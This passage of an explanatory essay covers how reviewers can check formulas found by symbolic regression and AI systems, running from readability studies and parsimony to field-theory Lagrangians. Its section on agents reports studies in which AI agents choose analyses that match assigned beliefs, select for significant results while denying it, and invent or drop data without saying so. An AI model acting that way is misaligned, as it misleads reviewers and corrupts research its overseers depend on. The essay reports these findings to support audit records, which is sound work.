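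Participants who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary flats, although the model was more accurate than they were, they followed its predictions no more closely than other participants followed the eight-feature model when shown only its output.

The researchers also included a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high, because it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't:

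| Experiment | Participants | What was new | Effect of seeing the coefficients on correcting the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | Harmful |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Harmful |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before seeing the model | No significant effect |
| 4 | 800 | Half the participants got a warning about unusual flats | Harmful without the warning, no significant effect with it |

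Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the coefficients distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. Anchoring may also have contributed in the first two experiments, where people guessed the model's prediction before giving their own price. Those who understood the model guessed a high number and may then have stuck close to it. Showing all eight coefficients seemed to be the worst choice overall, since in an unplanned analysis the people who saw them did worst at guessing the model's predictions, at following them on ordinary flats and at estimating prices.

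### Flat buyers and physicists

Physicists reading equations might do much better. They know the standard checks, they can take days over a formula, and their job as referees is to look for faults. The participants were paid a fixed fee of $1 to $2.50 to price a series of flats, and nobody asked them to criticise the model.

The researchers themselves acted more like referees. They saw from the coefficients that the model overvalued bathrooms, and invented the three-bathroom flat to expose the problem. They point out that this would have been harder with a hidden model. So although the coefficients distracted participants, they helped people who were looking for a failure see where the model would go wrong.

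But the participants could use common sense, since most people know that a one-bedroom flat doesn't need three bathrooms. A physicist reading a new law about an unfamiliar material may have no such knowledge to check it against, and a neat formula could anchor an expert's judgment too. The experiments are weak evidence about how often physicists miss errors, but they are a good reason not to assume that seeing a formula is enough to catch its errors.

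The remedies from the third and fourth experiments would be easy to copy. Before opening the formula, reviewers could write down how they expect it to behave in the limiting cases and roughly what values it should give. The developer could also mark any inputs unlike anything in the data.

### Readable formulas can still be wrong

Research on equations has focused more on whether people can read them than on whether people notice errors in them. *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* (2025) finds that most researchers in equation discovery equate interpretability with sparsity, meaning few terms.

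Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, tried to measure how readable formulas are. They sent an online survey to students and faculty and posted it on Reddit and Twitter. Each of the 334 respondents answered eight questions. One question asked for the value of (5x₁ + 1)/cos(x₂ − 3.14) when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 6.28, with four options (the answer is −41). Another asked whether 5·√sin(x − 3.14) is always defined for x between −1 and 1. It isn't, because the sine is negative over about half of that range.

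The team multiplied the share of correct answers by the respondents' confidence, and fitted a formula to the result:

readability = 79.1 − 0.2·(symbols) − 0.5·(operations) − 3.4·(non-arithmetic operations) − 4.5·(non-arithmetic operations nested directly in one another).

Nesting lowers a formula's score far more than length does. Putting one more sine inside another lowers it by 8.6 points, while adding a plain variable to a sum lowers it by only 0.9. The measure is rough, since it explains only about half of the variation in the answers, and the team didn't separate experts from beginners.

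With the constants left out and r² written as r·r, Newton's law scores about 76 on this scale and the wrong law m₁/e^r scores about 74. Almost any limit on readability would therefore accept both or reject both.

*Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data* (Icke and Rosenberg, 2012) comes somewhat closer to testing experts. Its 20 participants had graduate degrees or were studying for them, in fields from physics to accounting. Each person looked at a formula for ten seconds and then wrote it down from memory. Participants rated formulas of up to seven symbols as easy. Nobody correctly reproduced either of two formulas with 16 and 17 symbols.

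A formula's structure, as well as its length, affected how many people copied it correctly. Twelve people correctly copied log(x) + log(y) − log(t) − log(x), but only two did so for another formula with the same number of symbols. The first formula is needlessly long because its two log(x) terms cancel, but the test scored only copying, so people got no credit for noticing this.

Ten seconds is also a very strict limit, and a referee can keep looking at the formula. Still, *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) suggests that formulas of more than roughly 10 or 20 nodes may already be hard for people to read, and people failed the copying test at that same length.

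No one in the survey or the copying test was asked to find an error. Researchers could easily test this skill directly by planting errors in formulas from several fields, giving the formulas to specialists with and without a list of checks, and counting how many errors each group finds.

### What the finished formula leaves out

Even a reader who makes no mistakes can miss problems that arose before the formula existed. Suppose a calibration error makes every distance in a dataset 10% too large. The search could still return an inverse-square law with the right form, but its constant would be 21% too large. Algebra would not expose the error, so someone would have to measure the constant independently.

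A developer can also keep only convenient data, such as the planets between 1.8 and 2.2 AU, where the wrong law of gravity fits well.

Searches also produce many formulas that nobody outside the team sees. *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* (2026), on collisions between heavy atomic nuclei, shows how a team can disclose its selection process. The published equations came from 25 independent PySR runs. The researchers excluded any equation with a singularity inside the range of the data and preferred the simpler equation when two were similarly accurate.

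If a paper doesn't say how many formulas were tried, readers can't tell how impressive the chosen one is. Suppose a worthless formula has a 5% chance of passing some test by luck. If a developer tests 25 such formulas independently, the chance that at least one passes is 72%.

AI agents make it much cheaper to try again. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) notes that running one more version of an experiment with AI agents takes only "seconds and pennies", while there are still a vast number of defensible ways to set it up. Most of the direct evidence on how agents use this freedom comes from statistical analysis in social science, but searching for formulas involves the same kinds of choices about data, settings and candidates.

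In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers assigned beliefs to AI agents and gave them data to analyse. After exploring, the agents tended to pick final analyses that agreed with those beliefs, and many of their reports passed a methodological review.

Asking an agent to behave well may not be enough. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) examines a reanalysis of data on immigration and support for welfare. GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, but it was still 2.42 times as likely to choose an analysis again when the result was statistically significant. Other agents didn't select for significance at all, and some did so strongly while claiming that they hadn't.

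*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) gives a more reassuring result. Researchers told two coding agents to choose the defensible analysis that best supported a hypothesis. The share of significantly negative estimates rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped completely. But one agent did change its verdicts, and in one run it loosened its threshold to accept a p-value of 0.10. A biased verdict is easier to catch because a reader can compare it with the numbers beside it.

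### The records a reviewer needs

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) measured how much records help, using two AI systems that carry out machine-learning research and write it up. Both systems used scores on the test data to decide which experiments to report, even when the training or validation results were weak. Both also sometimes invented data or used only part of the data supplied, without mentioning this in the papers they wrote.

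Luo and colleagues then asked a language model whether pieces of research contained such flaws. It was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% when also given the logs and code. The researchers recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code. Newer models would probably do better with the same records, but no auditor can learn of a discarded experiment from a paper that doesn't mention it.

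For a formula, the submission should include:

- the raw data, with every exclusion and the reason for it;
- the code that leads from the raw data to the formula;
- the number of runs, and the full Pareto front from each one, including the runs that failed;
- the rule for choosing the final formula, with a dated record of when the developer adopted it;
- the number of times the developer or an agent looked at results on the test data;
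- complete logs from any AI agent, recorded automatically by the computer that ran it.

The automatic recording matters because an agent's own account of its choices can be wrong. Reviewers who have the same agent and data can also repeat the analysis many times. *Inference after coding agents* uses such repeats to estimate how strongly an agent selects its results and to correct for that selection, though this requires many extra runs.

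A dishonest developer could still run the search repeatedly in private and submit only the logs of the run that worked. Registering the plan before anyone collects the data would make this harder, as would testing the formula on measurements the developer has never had.

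## Is the simplest formula that fits the data the true one?

A reviewer with complete records can see every formula that a search considered, and will often find several that fit the data about equally well. Reviewers usually choose the simplest one, a rule called parsimony or Occam's razor.

### Reasons to prefer short formulas

The best argument for preferring simpler formulas is that they are less likely to overfit, which means to fit the noise in the data along with the pattern. For example, a polynomial of degree nine can pass exactly through ten noisy measurements of a straight line. But the curve bends to follow every measurement error, so it will usually predict an eleventh measurement worse than the line does.

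The argument for preferring simple formulas is weaker than it used to look. In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) review evidence that very complex models, some with more parameters than data points, can also be robust to noise. They conclude that parsimony improves predictions when a model's simplifying assumptions are reliable and harms them when the assumptions are wrong. For example, it is sensible to assume that an untested drug does nothing until a trial shows otherwise, but aspirin has proven effects on the body, so it is more sensible to assume that it has several side effects than none.

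Short formulas also tend to extrapolate better, but the wrong law of gravity in the previous section is a counterexample. Near 2 AU from a single star, k·m₁/e^r fits about as well as Newton's law, which for one star is k·m₁/r². The false law has six nodes in its expression tree and the true one has seven, so the simplest formula that fits is false. (In turbulence research, a short equation that fitted stored data well made simulations unstable.)

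Defenders of parsimony also point to physics, where a few compact laws explain an enormous range of observations. That record is biased because it leaves out any laws too long for scientists to find. Historians dispute even the standard example, Copernicus's system. *Razor sharp* (2023) recounts Arthur Koestler's point that Copernicus kept perfect circles and uniform motion, and so ended up with about as many circles as Ptolemy. Thomas Kuhn judged the new system neither more accurate nor significantly simpler than the old one.

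Simplicity has been a less reliable guide in biology. *Elegant Science* (2018) quotes Francis Crick's warning that Occam's razor "can be a very dangerous implement in biology". Evolution works without foresight, so its solutions can be inelegant.

### Description length

Most symbolic regression programs balance accuracy against simplicity with a rule of thumb, such as PySR's score. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, derive the balance from probability theory instead. The probability that a formula m is the true one, given data D, is

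p(m|D) = e^(−ℒ) / Z, where ℒ = −log p(D|m) − log p(m).

Here p(m) is the prior, or how plausible the formula was before anyone saw the data. The term p(D|m) is the probability of the data if the formula is true, averaged over the values its constants might have. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The quantity ℒ is also a description length. With logarithms to base 2, it is the number of bits needed to send someone the formula and then the data compressed with it. The most probable formula is therefore the one that compresses the data most.

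For N measurements and a formula with k constants, the description length is approximately

ℒ ≈ −log p(D|m, θ̂) + ½(k + 1)·log N − log p(m),

where θ̂ stands for the best-fitting constants. The first term measures how badly the formula fits. The second is the cost of the constants, including one for the unknown noise level, and the third is the cost of the formula itself. The cost of the constants isn't an arbitrary penalty. It comes from the averaging, because a formula that fits well for only a few values of its constants gets credit for only those few.

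The invented pendulum data from earlier show how this works. Suppose there are 30 timings, recorded to the nearest millisecond, and the prior charges 4 bits per node:

| Candidate for the period | Bits for the data | Bits for the constants | Bits for the formula | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 326 | 5 | 4 | 335 |
| a·√L | 261 | 5 | 16 | 282 |
| √L·(a + b·θ²) | 191 | 7 | 40 | 238 |
| √L·(a + b·θ²) + d·sin(L) | 185 | 10 | 60 | 255 |

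The description length is about 16 bits shorter with the θ² formula than with the sine formula, which makes the θ² formula more than 60,000 times as probable. This choice is also less fragile than PySR's. PySR switched to the sine formula when its loss fell to 0.00025, but even at that loss the θ² formula has a description length 12 bits shorter. With 70 or more timings at the same losses, the sine formula would have the shorter description length. An improvement that persists in that much data is a sign that the θ² formula is missing something real, although adding a sine of the length is the wrong way to fix it.

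Guimerà and Sales-Pardo compared their own Bayesian program with PySR on its default settings. In one test the data were the number 31 plus noise, with 10, 100 or 1,000 points and four noise levels. The Bayesian program found a constant every time. PySR never did, and instead returned a relationship that didn't exist. PySR's default rule selects for a sharp improvement over the next simpler formula, and no formula is simpler than a constant. In a second test, where the true formula was a straight line, PySR did well when the noise was low but overfitted badly when it was high. Users can change PySR's selection rule, but many will leave the default in place.

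### When more data lead to the true formula

As measurements accumulate, the misfit term grows in proportion to N, while the cost of the constants grows only logarithmically and the prior stays fixed. A formula that predicts worse must eventually lose, however much the prior favoured it. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo conclude that the probability of selecting the true formula approaches 1. This result depends on several conditions:

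- Each measurement equals the true formula's value plus Gaussian noise that averages zero and has a fixed spread.
- The true formula is among the candidates, and its prior probability is above zero.
- The fit is sharply best around one set of constants, and the prior for the constants is smooth there. The approximation above needs this.
- The measurements include conditions in which the candidates give different predictions.
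- The search actually reaches the true formula.

Real projects can easily break these conditions. The pendulum's exact law isn't a candidate if K is missing from the list of functions, and a calibration error that makes every distance 10% too large does not average out to zero.

The guarantee also assumes unlimited data. For any finite dataset, there is a noise level above which no method can identify the true formula from the data alone. Close to that level, many very different formulas have similar description lengths. Statisticians call such a collection a Rashomon set. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo write that such collections seem to be the norm in real datasets, and that even the most probable formula often has a low probability. A developer should therefore submit every formula whose description length is within a few bits of the shortest.

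### Simple in which language?

The cost of a formula depends on the language in which it is written, and a change of variables can reverse the order of two candidates. Suppose two engineers disagree about how a car's fuel use depends on its speed v. One thinks that the litres burned per kilometre, f, rise in a straight line. The other thinks that the kilometres travelled per litre, g, fall in a straight line. Since g = 1/f, each claim can be written in either variable:

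| Claim | Written for f | Written for g |
|---|---|---|
| First engineer | f = a + b·v (5 nodes) | g = 1/(a + b·v) (7 nodes) |
| Second engineer | f = 1/(c − d·v) (7 nodes) | g = c − d·v (5 nodes) |

If the data can't separate the two claims, a search that uses f will return the first engineer's law and a search that uses g will return the second's, so the answer to a question about engines depends on the choice of unit.

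The list of allowed functions has a similar effect. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo use the prior

p(m) = exp[−Σ(α·n + β·n²)],

where the sum covers every operator, n is the number of times that the operator appears in the formula, and α and β are set separately for each operator. They choose these values to match how often the operators appear in a collection of existing formulas. A law that needs unfamiliar functions therefore starts at a disadvantage. They concede that the prior is "in a sense" arbitrary, but it is at least explicit, so a reviewer can object to it or try another.

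With enough data, the choice of language stops mattering. Translating a formula into another language adds at most the fixed number of bits needed to define the missing functions, and the evidence eventually outweighs them. But with only the 30 pendulum timings, a 20-bit penalty would have changed the answer.

Some preference for short formulas is unavoidable. There are exponentially more long formulas than short ones, so treating them all as equally likely means expecting a long one. This doesn't prove that true laws are short. Roche (2018) argues in *The Perils of Parsimony* against the general claim that the more parsimonious of two theories is more probable, other things being equal.

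Reviewers should also be wary of their own preference for simplicity. In behavioural experiments, Piasini, Liu and colleagues (*How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, 2025) found that people tend to choose the simpler of two explanations for uncertain data, even when doing so misleads them.

### One constant that encodes all the data

Counting a formula's adjustable constants is a common way to measure its simplicity, but it can fail badly. In 2018 Steven Piantadosi showed this with a formula that has one constant and can fit any scatter plot. He demonstrated it with a plot in the shape of an elephant, as Mother Jones' *How to Draw an Elephant Using Trigonometry* (2018) reported.

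The trick is easiest to see in decimals. Suppose the data are 0.27, 0.83 and 0.51. Writing their digits in a row gives a single constant, α = 0.278351, which is close to the first value. Multiplying α by 100 and dropping the whole-number part leaves 0.8351, which is close to the second value. Doing the same again leaves 0.51, the third. Adding more digits to α encodes a longer list in the same way.

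Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, works through the same idea in binary, with τ bits for each value. The value at position x is then 2^(τx)·α with the whole part dropped. Dropping the whole part looks suspicious in a law of nature, but a sine can do the job instead, because sin(2πy) stays the same when y changes by a whole number. If each value z is first converted to arcsin(√z)/2π, and α is redefined to match, the result is

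f(x) = sin²(2^(τx) · arcsin √α).

This formula is smooth and has 12 nodes, whatever data it fits. Boué changes α to make it reproduce drawings of animals, small colour images and a recording of a voice saying "Hello world".

The formula also does not predict new data. Boué encoded 95 daily values of the S&P 500 share index in an α of about 230 digits. The formula reproduced those values, but its output for later days was random.

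Counting bits instead of constants shows how complex the formula is. Fifty values at 8 bits each make 400 bits of data, and α needs the same 400 bits, or about 120 decimal digits. At 4 bits per node, the rest of the formula adds another 48 bits, so the full description takes 448 bits and is longer than the data. If the fifty values lay exactly on a straight line, a formula with five nodes and two 16-bit constants would describe them in 52 bits.

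The approximate description length given earlier would miss this because it assumes that each constant needs only ordinary precision, and so assigns less than 3 bits to α. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo also give a more exact version with an additional term, ½·log|I(θ̂)|, which grows when small changes in the constants cause large changes in the predictions. At the fiftieth value, Boué's formula multiplies any small change in α by roughly 2³⁹², so the additional term comes to about 390 bits. A reviewer without the software can ask how many digits of each constant the formula needs.

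The trick makes parameter counts misleading because "simple" has two meanings. Dubova and colleagues distinguish parsimony by components, which means having few variables, causes or mechanisms, from parsimony by constraints, which means being able to fit few patterns of data. Boué's formula has very few components and almost no constraints. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electric charge, has many components but makes extremely precise predictions. The constraints protect against overfitting, but readers of a formula see its components.

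### Two laws with the same solution

Even perfect data may not be enough. The single hump in shallow water satisfied two different laws, and the wrong one was shorter. Two such laws can also be equally short. Morina, Scholl and Holler (2026), in *Symbolic Recovery of PDEs from Measurement Data*, give a small example. Suppose a quantity u varies along a line and over time as

u(x, t) = e^(x − t).

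Its rate of change in time is u_t = −u, and its slope along the line is u_x = u. It therefore satisfies

u_t = a₁·u + a₂·u_x

for every pair of coefficients with a₁ + a₂ = −1. Two of these laws have a single term. Under u_t = −u, the quantity decays at every point. Under u_t = −u_x, nothing decays and the whole pattern moves to the right. These are completely different physical claims, and they are equally short, so parsimony can't choose between them. Again, only data from a different solution can: if the quantity starts as a single hump, the hump will either shrink where it is or travel.

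Morina and colleagues state the condition for a unique answer. If any two candidate laws give the same result on the observed solution and its derivatives, they must be the same law:

f₁(u, u_x, …) = f₂(u, u_x, …) on the observed solution implies f₁ = f₂.

Only one linear law fits a solution if and only if none of the terms on the law's right-hand side is a weighted sum of the others. More than one law fits u = e^(x − t), because u_x equals u. For u = (x + 2t)·e^t, the slope u_x = e^t is not a constant multiple of u, so the only linear law in u and u_x that fits is u_t = u + 2u_x.

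They prove that their method, which builds formulas inside a specially designed neural network, finds a law consistent with the solution as the measurements become complete and the noise vanishes. The proof assumes that the network can express the true law and that the solution is smooth enough. If several laws fit the solution, the method finds one with the smallest penalty, and if the uniqueness condition holds, it finds the true one.

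In their numerical test on e^(x − t), the method returned u_t = −0.982u − 0.016u_x, which is almost pure decay. The penalty adds up the sizes of the coefficients. That sum is 1 for pure decay, for pure movement and for every mixture in between, so it gave no reason to prefer decay. Yet anyone who saw only the printed equation would conclude that the quantity decays. For the solution with a unique law, the method returned

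u_t = 1.006u + 2.116u_x − 0.535 − 0.005u_x²,

which has the two correct terms, roughly the right coefficients and a constant that shouldn't be there.

Physicists can write one field theory in several equivalent forms, so different equations aren't always rival claims. Decay and movement are rival claims, though, because they imply different things about the hump.

### Short but not understood

Suppose the simplest formula is also the true one. Conor Rowan and Alireza Doostan, who wrote *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning*, argue that it may still not be understood. They imagine an experiment on a beam fixed at one end, in which a force F pushes the free end a distance u. A search returns

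u = λ₁F − λ₂F².

An engineer can interpret both terms using knowledge of mechanics that the equation doesn't supply. The first is ordinary elastic bending and the second reflects the beam getting stiffer as it bends. The engineer also knows from mechanics not to trust the equation beyond F = λ₁/(2λ₂), where it predicts that pushing harder bends the beam less. If F were instead hours of study and u a test score relative to the average, the equation would be just as short, but nobody could say what its terms mean or where it stops applying.

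Rowan and Doostan define a learned model as interpretable if people can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it fills a known empirical slot in a theory derived that way. By this definition, a long formula can be interpretable. One of their examples is an unwieldy expression for the energy stored in a stretched material, full of exponentials inside a logarithm. Engineers know what it represents, even though they can't see its behaviour at a glance. Kepler's laws of planetary motion, however, were short and accurate but not interpretable until Newton derived them about 70 years later.

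Newton's derivation also produced a practical correction to Kepler's third law, which says that the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its orbit's size, with the same constant for every planet. In Newton's version, the constant is inversely proportional to the combined mass of the Sun and the planet, so it is about 0.1% lower for Jupiter than for a very light planet. This correction can't be inferred from Kepler's formula alone.

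Under this definition, a new fundamental principle can never count as interpretable, because it can't be derived from anything more basic. On this view, Newton's law of gravitation was not interpretable when he published it, even though it made Kepler's laws interpretable. Rowan and Doostan accept this odd consequence. They value a short equation because somebody may derive it later, which is hardly conceivable for a neural network's equation.

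Their argument weakens claims about understanding more than claims about checking. Astronomers could test Kepler's laws against observations without knowing why the laws held, and a reviewer can test a formula from an AI system in the same way. But without a derivation, the reviewer has to find out by experiment where the formula fails.

In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) call parsimony "more than a statistical regulariser" and consider it a requirement for scientific discovery, partly because so many different methods for finding equations rely on it. This shared reliance is weak evidence because, as Posner and colleagues acknowledge, the methods have mostly rediscovered already known equations for isolated systems, and those equations are short.

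Their more useful idea is to apply parsimony to a whole body of knowledge instead of to each equation. They propose "mechanistic world models", which would explain many systems with a small library of reusable mechanisms. Training would minimise the sum of the library's complexity, a penalty for failing to reuse its mechanisms, and the prediction errors across all the systems. A complicated mechanism could still be worth including if it explained many things, as Newton's mechanics explains planets, tides and falling apples. Rowan and Doostan want something similar from a derivation, since they also value interpretation for connecting many phenomena to a few principles.

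No existing system does all of this, and Posner and colleagues admit that many distinct equations can fit the same data. But requiring one mechanism to work across several systems can settle questions that a single dataset can't. For example, the equations for decay and movement fit e^(x − t) equally well, but at most one can also fit the hump.

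## Why are field theories hard to capture in short equations?

Most of the laws discussed so far describe a few numbers, such as a pendulum's period or the concentration in a flask. The basic quantities of a field theory are fields, such as the temperature in a room or the velocity of water in a pipe, which have a value at every point in space and time.

Physicists often write such a theory as a Lagrangian, L, an expression that is usually kinetic energy minus potential energy. The integral of L over space and time is the action,

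S = ∫ L d³x dt,

and the fields evolve so that tiny changes to their history leave S unchanged. A standard recipe, the Euler–Lagrange equation, turns L into equations of motion. For a ball of mass m at height x, L = ½mẋ² − mgx, and the recipe gives ẍ = −g, where each dot means a rate of change in time.

An effective field theory describes only what happens below some energy, or above some length. Extra terms in its Lagrangian represent the effects of physics at shorter lengths.

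### Short law, long solutions

People who call field theories too complicated for short equations may mean the law, its solutions, or its description at a coarser scale. These can differ a great deal in length:

| Theory | Law | Solutions | Coarser description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat in a uniform rod | One term | Sums of simple waves that fade | The same law |
| Flow of water | One line | No general formula | No exact short formula known |
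| Gluons | One line | Usually very long, occasionally one term | An endless series for protons and other composite particles, ordered by energy |

The law for water is the Navier–Stokes equation,

∂v/∂t = −(v·∇)v − ∇p/ρ + ν∇²v, with ∇·v = 0,

where v is the velocity, p the pressure, ρ the density and ν the viscosity. It easily passes any test of length, but it doesn't give anyone a formula for the flow behind a ship.

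Averaging causes a separate problem. The heat equation never multiplies the temperature by itself, so average temperatures obey the same equation as exact ones. The Navier–Stokes equation multiplies velocities together, and the average of a product is not the product of the averages. If half of a region moves at speed 1 and half at speed 3, the average speed is 2 and its square is 4, but the average of the squares is 5. A coarse simulation stores only the average speed, so it needs an additional formula or model, called a closure, to account for the missing 1.

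### Counting the candidates

The law for water flow is short, but SINDy has to pick the law's terms from a very long list of candidates, which must include every field, its derivatives and their products.

In a two-dimensional flow, each of the two velocity components has a value, two first derivatives and three second derivatives, which makes 12 quantities in total. The number of products of up to d of q quantities, counting the constant 1, is the binomial coefficient C(q + d, d), so 12 quantities give C(15, 3) = 455 products up to degree three. In three dimensions, each of the three components has 1 + 3 + 6 quantities, which makes 30 in total and 5,456 products up to the same degree. Adding the pressure and its derivatives raises the count to 12,341. The true law for one velocity component uses seven of these products. Leaving out pressure but including velocity derivatives up to fourth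 order gives 204,156 products.

Correlated terms are a harder problem than the length of the list. A computer can run a regression with 12,341 columns, but correlated terms already cause errors in SINDy with much shorter libraries.

### What symmetry removes

Physicists shorten the list by keeping only the terms that the symmetries of the problem allow. If a fluid's acceleration could depend on the second derivatives of its velocity in any linear way, the law would have 54 coefficients, because there are three equations and 18 second derivatives in each. But if the fluid has no preferred direction, rotating the whole experiment must leave the law unchanged, and only the combinations ∇²v and ∇(∇·v) are allowed. In an incompressible fluid the second of these is zero, which leaves one coefficient, the viscosity.

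*Discovering Symbolic Differential Equations with Symmetry Invariants* (Yang, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) turns this reasoning into a general method. The method replaces the ordinary variables with invariants, which are combinations of them that the symmetry leaves unchanged. A known theorem guarantees that any equation with the symmetry can be written in invariants alone, so the search excludes equations that lack the symmetry without losing any valid candidates.

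One of their tests concerns a fluid seeping through a porous material whose properties depend only on the distance from the centre. In ordinary variables, the pressure u obeys

u_xx + u_yy − 8x·u_x − 8y·u_y + e^(4(x² + y²)) = 0.

With the invariants I₁ = ½(x² + y²), I₂ = x·u_x + y·u_y and I₃ = u_xx + u_yy, this becomes

I₃ − 8I₂ + e^(8I₁) = 0.

Each method had 100 runs per equation, on clean simulated data. The table gives the share of runs that found exactly the right terms:

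| Equation | Method | Ordinary variables | Invariants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seepage | PySR | 0% | 79% |
| Shallow-water waves | PySR | 90% | 100% |
| Shallow-water waves | SINDy | 0% | 100% |
| Two reacting chemicals | PySR | 0% | 81% |
| Two reacting chemicals | SINDy | 53% | 54% |

SINDy's score of zero on the water waves is a little unfair, because its library lacked one of the true terms. For the reacting chemicals, the number of variables fell only from 17 to 16, so the smaller list can't explain much of PySR's improvement. The invariants probably helped because each one combines several pieces that PySR would otherwise have to assemble separately.

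Somebody has to know the symmetry beforehand, and the system must actually have it. When Yang and colleagues made the two chemicals diffuse at slightly different rates, strictly enforcing the symmetry hurt performance. A relaxed version, which allows symmetry-breaking terms but penalises them more heavily, still did better than a search with no symmetry. A reviewer should ask which version the developer used.

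### A list that never ends

Symmetry doesn't help enough when the correct list is infinite. Suppose two light particles interact by exchanging a heavy particle of mass M. The strength of the interaction is proportional to 1/(M² − p²), where p² is the square of the energy and momentum exchanged, in units where the speed of light is 1. Physicists working far below the energy M never produce the heavy particle, so they may write a theory that contains only the light ones. Their theory then has to reproduce

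1/(M² − p²) = (1/M²)·(1 + p²/M² + p⁴/M⁴ + …).

In the field equations, each extra factor of p² becomes two more derivatives, so no finite library contains the whole series. Stopping after n terms leaves out a fraction (p²/M²)ⁿ of the interaction:

| p/M | Missing after one term | Missing after three terms | Terms needed for 1% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.0001% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1.6% | 4 |
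| 0.9 | 81% | 53% | 22 |
| 0.99 | 98% | 94% | 230 |

The expression 1/(M² − p²) is short. The theory needs an endless series in its place only because it leaves out one of the fields, and that series fails completely at p = M. SINDy had the same trouble with the enzyme law, which is also a ratio.

A truncated series can still be an excellent theory. Enrico Fermi's theory of beta decay, from the 1930s, corresponds to the first term alone. The heavy particle is the W boson, whose mass is about 80,000 times the typical energy of a beta decay, so the next term changes the result by less than one part in a billion. Fermi's theory is useless at energies near the W's mass, and a reader could not have worked out that mass from its formula.

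Physicists now treat the Standard Model, the theory of all known particles and forces except gravity, in the same way. They sort possible extra terms by "dimension", which determines how quickly a term's effects grow with energy. The Standard Model's own terms have dimension four or less. The effects of dimension-six terms typically grow as (E/Λ)², where E is the energy of the experiment and Λ is the unknown mass of whatever causes them. In 2010 Bohdan Grzadkowski and colleagues counted 59 independent kinds of dimension-six term that conserve baryon number (the count of protons, neutrons and similar particles). Quarks and leptons come in three families, and giving each combination of families its own coefficient brings the total to 2,499 adjustable constants.

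This theory scores very badly on any count of terms. But a physicist can specify it in a sentence by naming the fields, the symmetries and the order at which the series stops, and software can generate the rest. *Generating particle physics Lagrangians with transformers* (Koay, Enberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the general principle that a Lagrangian contains every term its symmetries allow, and only those.

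An effective field theory includes every allowed term unless there is a reason to leave it out. This is nearly the opposite of sparse identification, in which SINDy assumes that a term is absent unless it is needed to fit the data. If an allowed term's coefficient turns out to be zero, physicists suspect a symmetry they hadn't noticed. A parsimony constraint that counts terms would push a developer to delete allowed terms just because they can't be detected in the current data. A reviewer would do better to ask for the list of fields and symmetries, the order of the expansion, the energy range, and an estimate of the first order left out.

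### Different Lagrangians, same physics

Wilfried Buchmüller and Daniel Wyler counted 80 dimension-six terms in 1986. The count later fell to 59 because some of the terms duplicated the effects of others.

Terms can be redundant in two main ways. The first is by being a total derivative. Adding a·x·ẋ to the ball's Lagrangian makes it longer, but this term is the time derivative of ½a·x², so its contributions to the equation of motion cancel. The ball falls the same way whatever the value of a, so no recording of its path can determine a.

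The other involves redefining a field. A field φ whose particles never interact has the Lagrangian

L = ½(∂φ)² − ½m²φ².

Now write φ = χ + cχ², where χ is a new field and c is a constant. The same theory becomes

L = ½(∂χ)² − ½m²χ² + 2cχ(∂χ)² + 2c²χ²(∂χ)² − cm²χ³ − ½c²m²χ⁴.

The last four terms cancel in every collision, so the particles still pass straight through each other, even though the terms look like interactions. A benchmark that compared the two Lagrangians symbol by symbol would mark one of them wrong. Physicists instead compare measurable consequences, such as the probabilities of collisions.

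Caglar, Kalabalik and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Schwarzschild Geodesic Motion with Lagrangian Neural Networks*, ran into this problem in a simpler setting, with one particle orbiting a black hole. Their network outputs a single number that serves as the Lagrangian, and the Euler–Lagrange equation converts it into accelerations. They trained it on simulated motion. The textbook answer, for a black hole with Schwarzschild radius r_s, is

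L = ½[−(1 − r_s/r)·ṫ² + ṙ²/(1 − r_s/r) + r²·φ̇²],

where r and φ give the particle's position, t is the time on a distant clock, and dots mean rates of change by the particle's own clock.

On eight test orbits, the network reproduced the slow rotation of the ellipse that general relativity predicts, and energy and angular momentum stayed constant to within a few percent. But its Lagrangian, unlike the textbook one, had terms that multiply different velocities together and a term that depends on position alone. Caglar and colleagues point out that many Lagrangians give identical motion, so accurate orbits aren't enough to identify the textbook form. If they had allowed only non-degenerate expressions quadratic in the velocities, the answer would have been unique up to a constant factor.

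Only some of the difference comes from harmless freedom in how a Lagrangian can be written. The team rescaled each coordinate and its velocity separately to make training work, and they warn that the learned function is therefore not just the physical Lagrangian expressed in other units. Some of the extra terms may also be errors. Someone reading the learned Lagrangian would struggle to tell these causes apart.

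### Software that writes field theories

Koay and colleagues trained a transformer with about 357 million parameters to write Lagrangians. The input is a list of particles with their spins and charges, and the output should be every term that the Standard Model's symmetries allow. On about 64,000 unseen examples, two versions of the model got the whole Lagrangian right 92.0% and 93.2% of the time.

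The model doesn't discover anything, because conventional software generated its training examples and could do the job without it. Koay and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a transformer can learn this kind of symbolic mathematics. The training examples contained at most six matter fields each, and the model performed worse with more. With ten fields, more than 99% of its Lagrangians still looked reasonable, but 13% did not conserve hypercharge, one of the Standard Model's charges.

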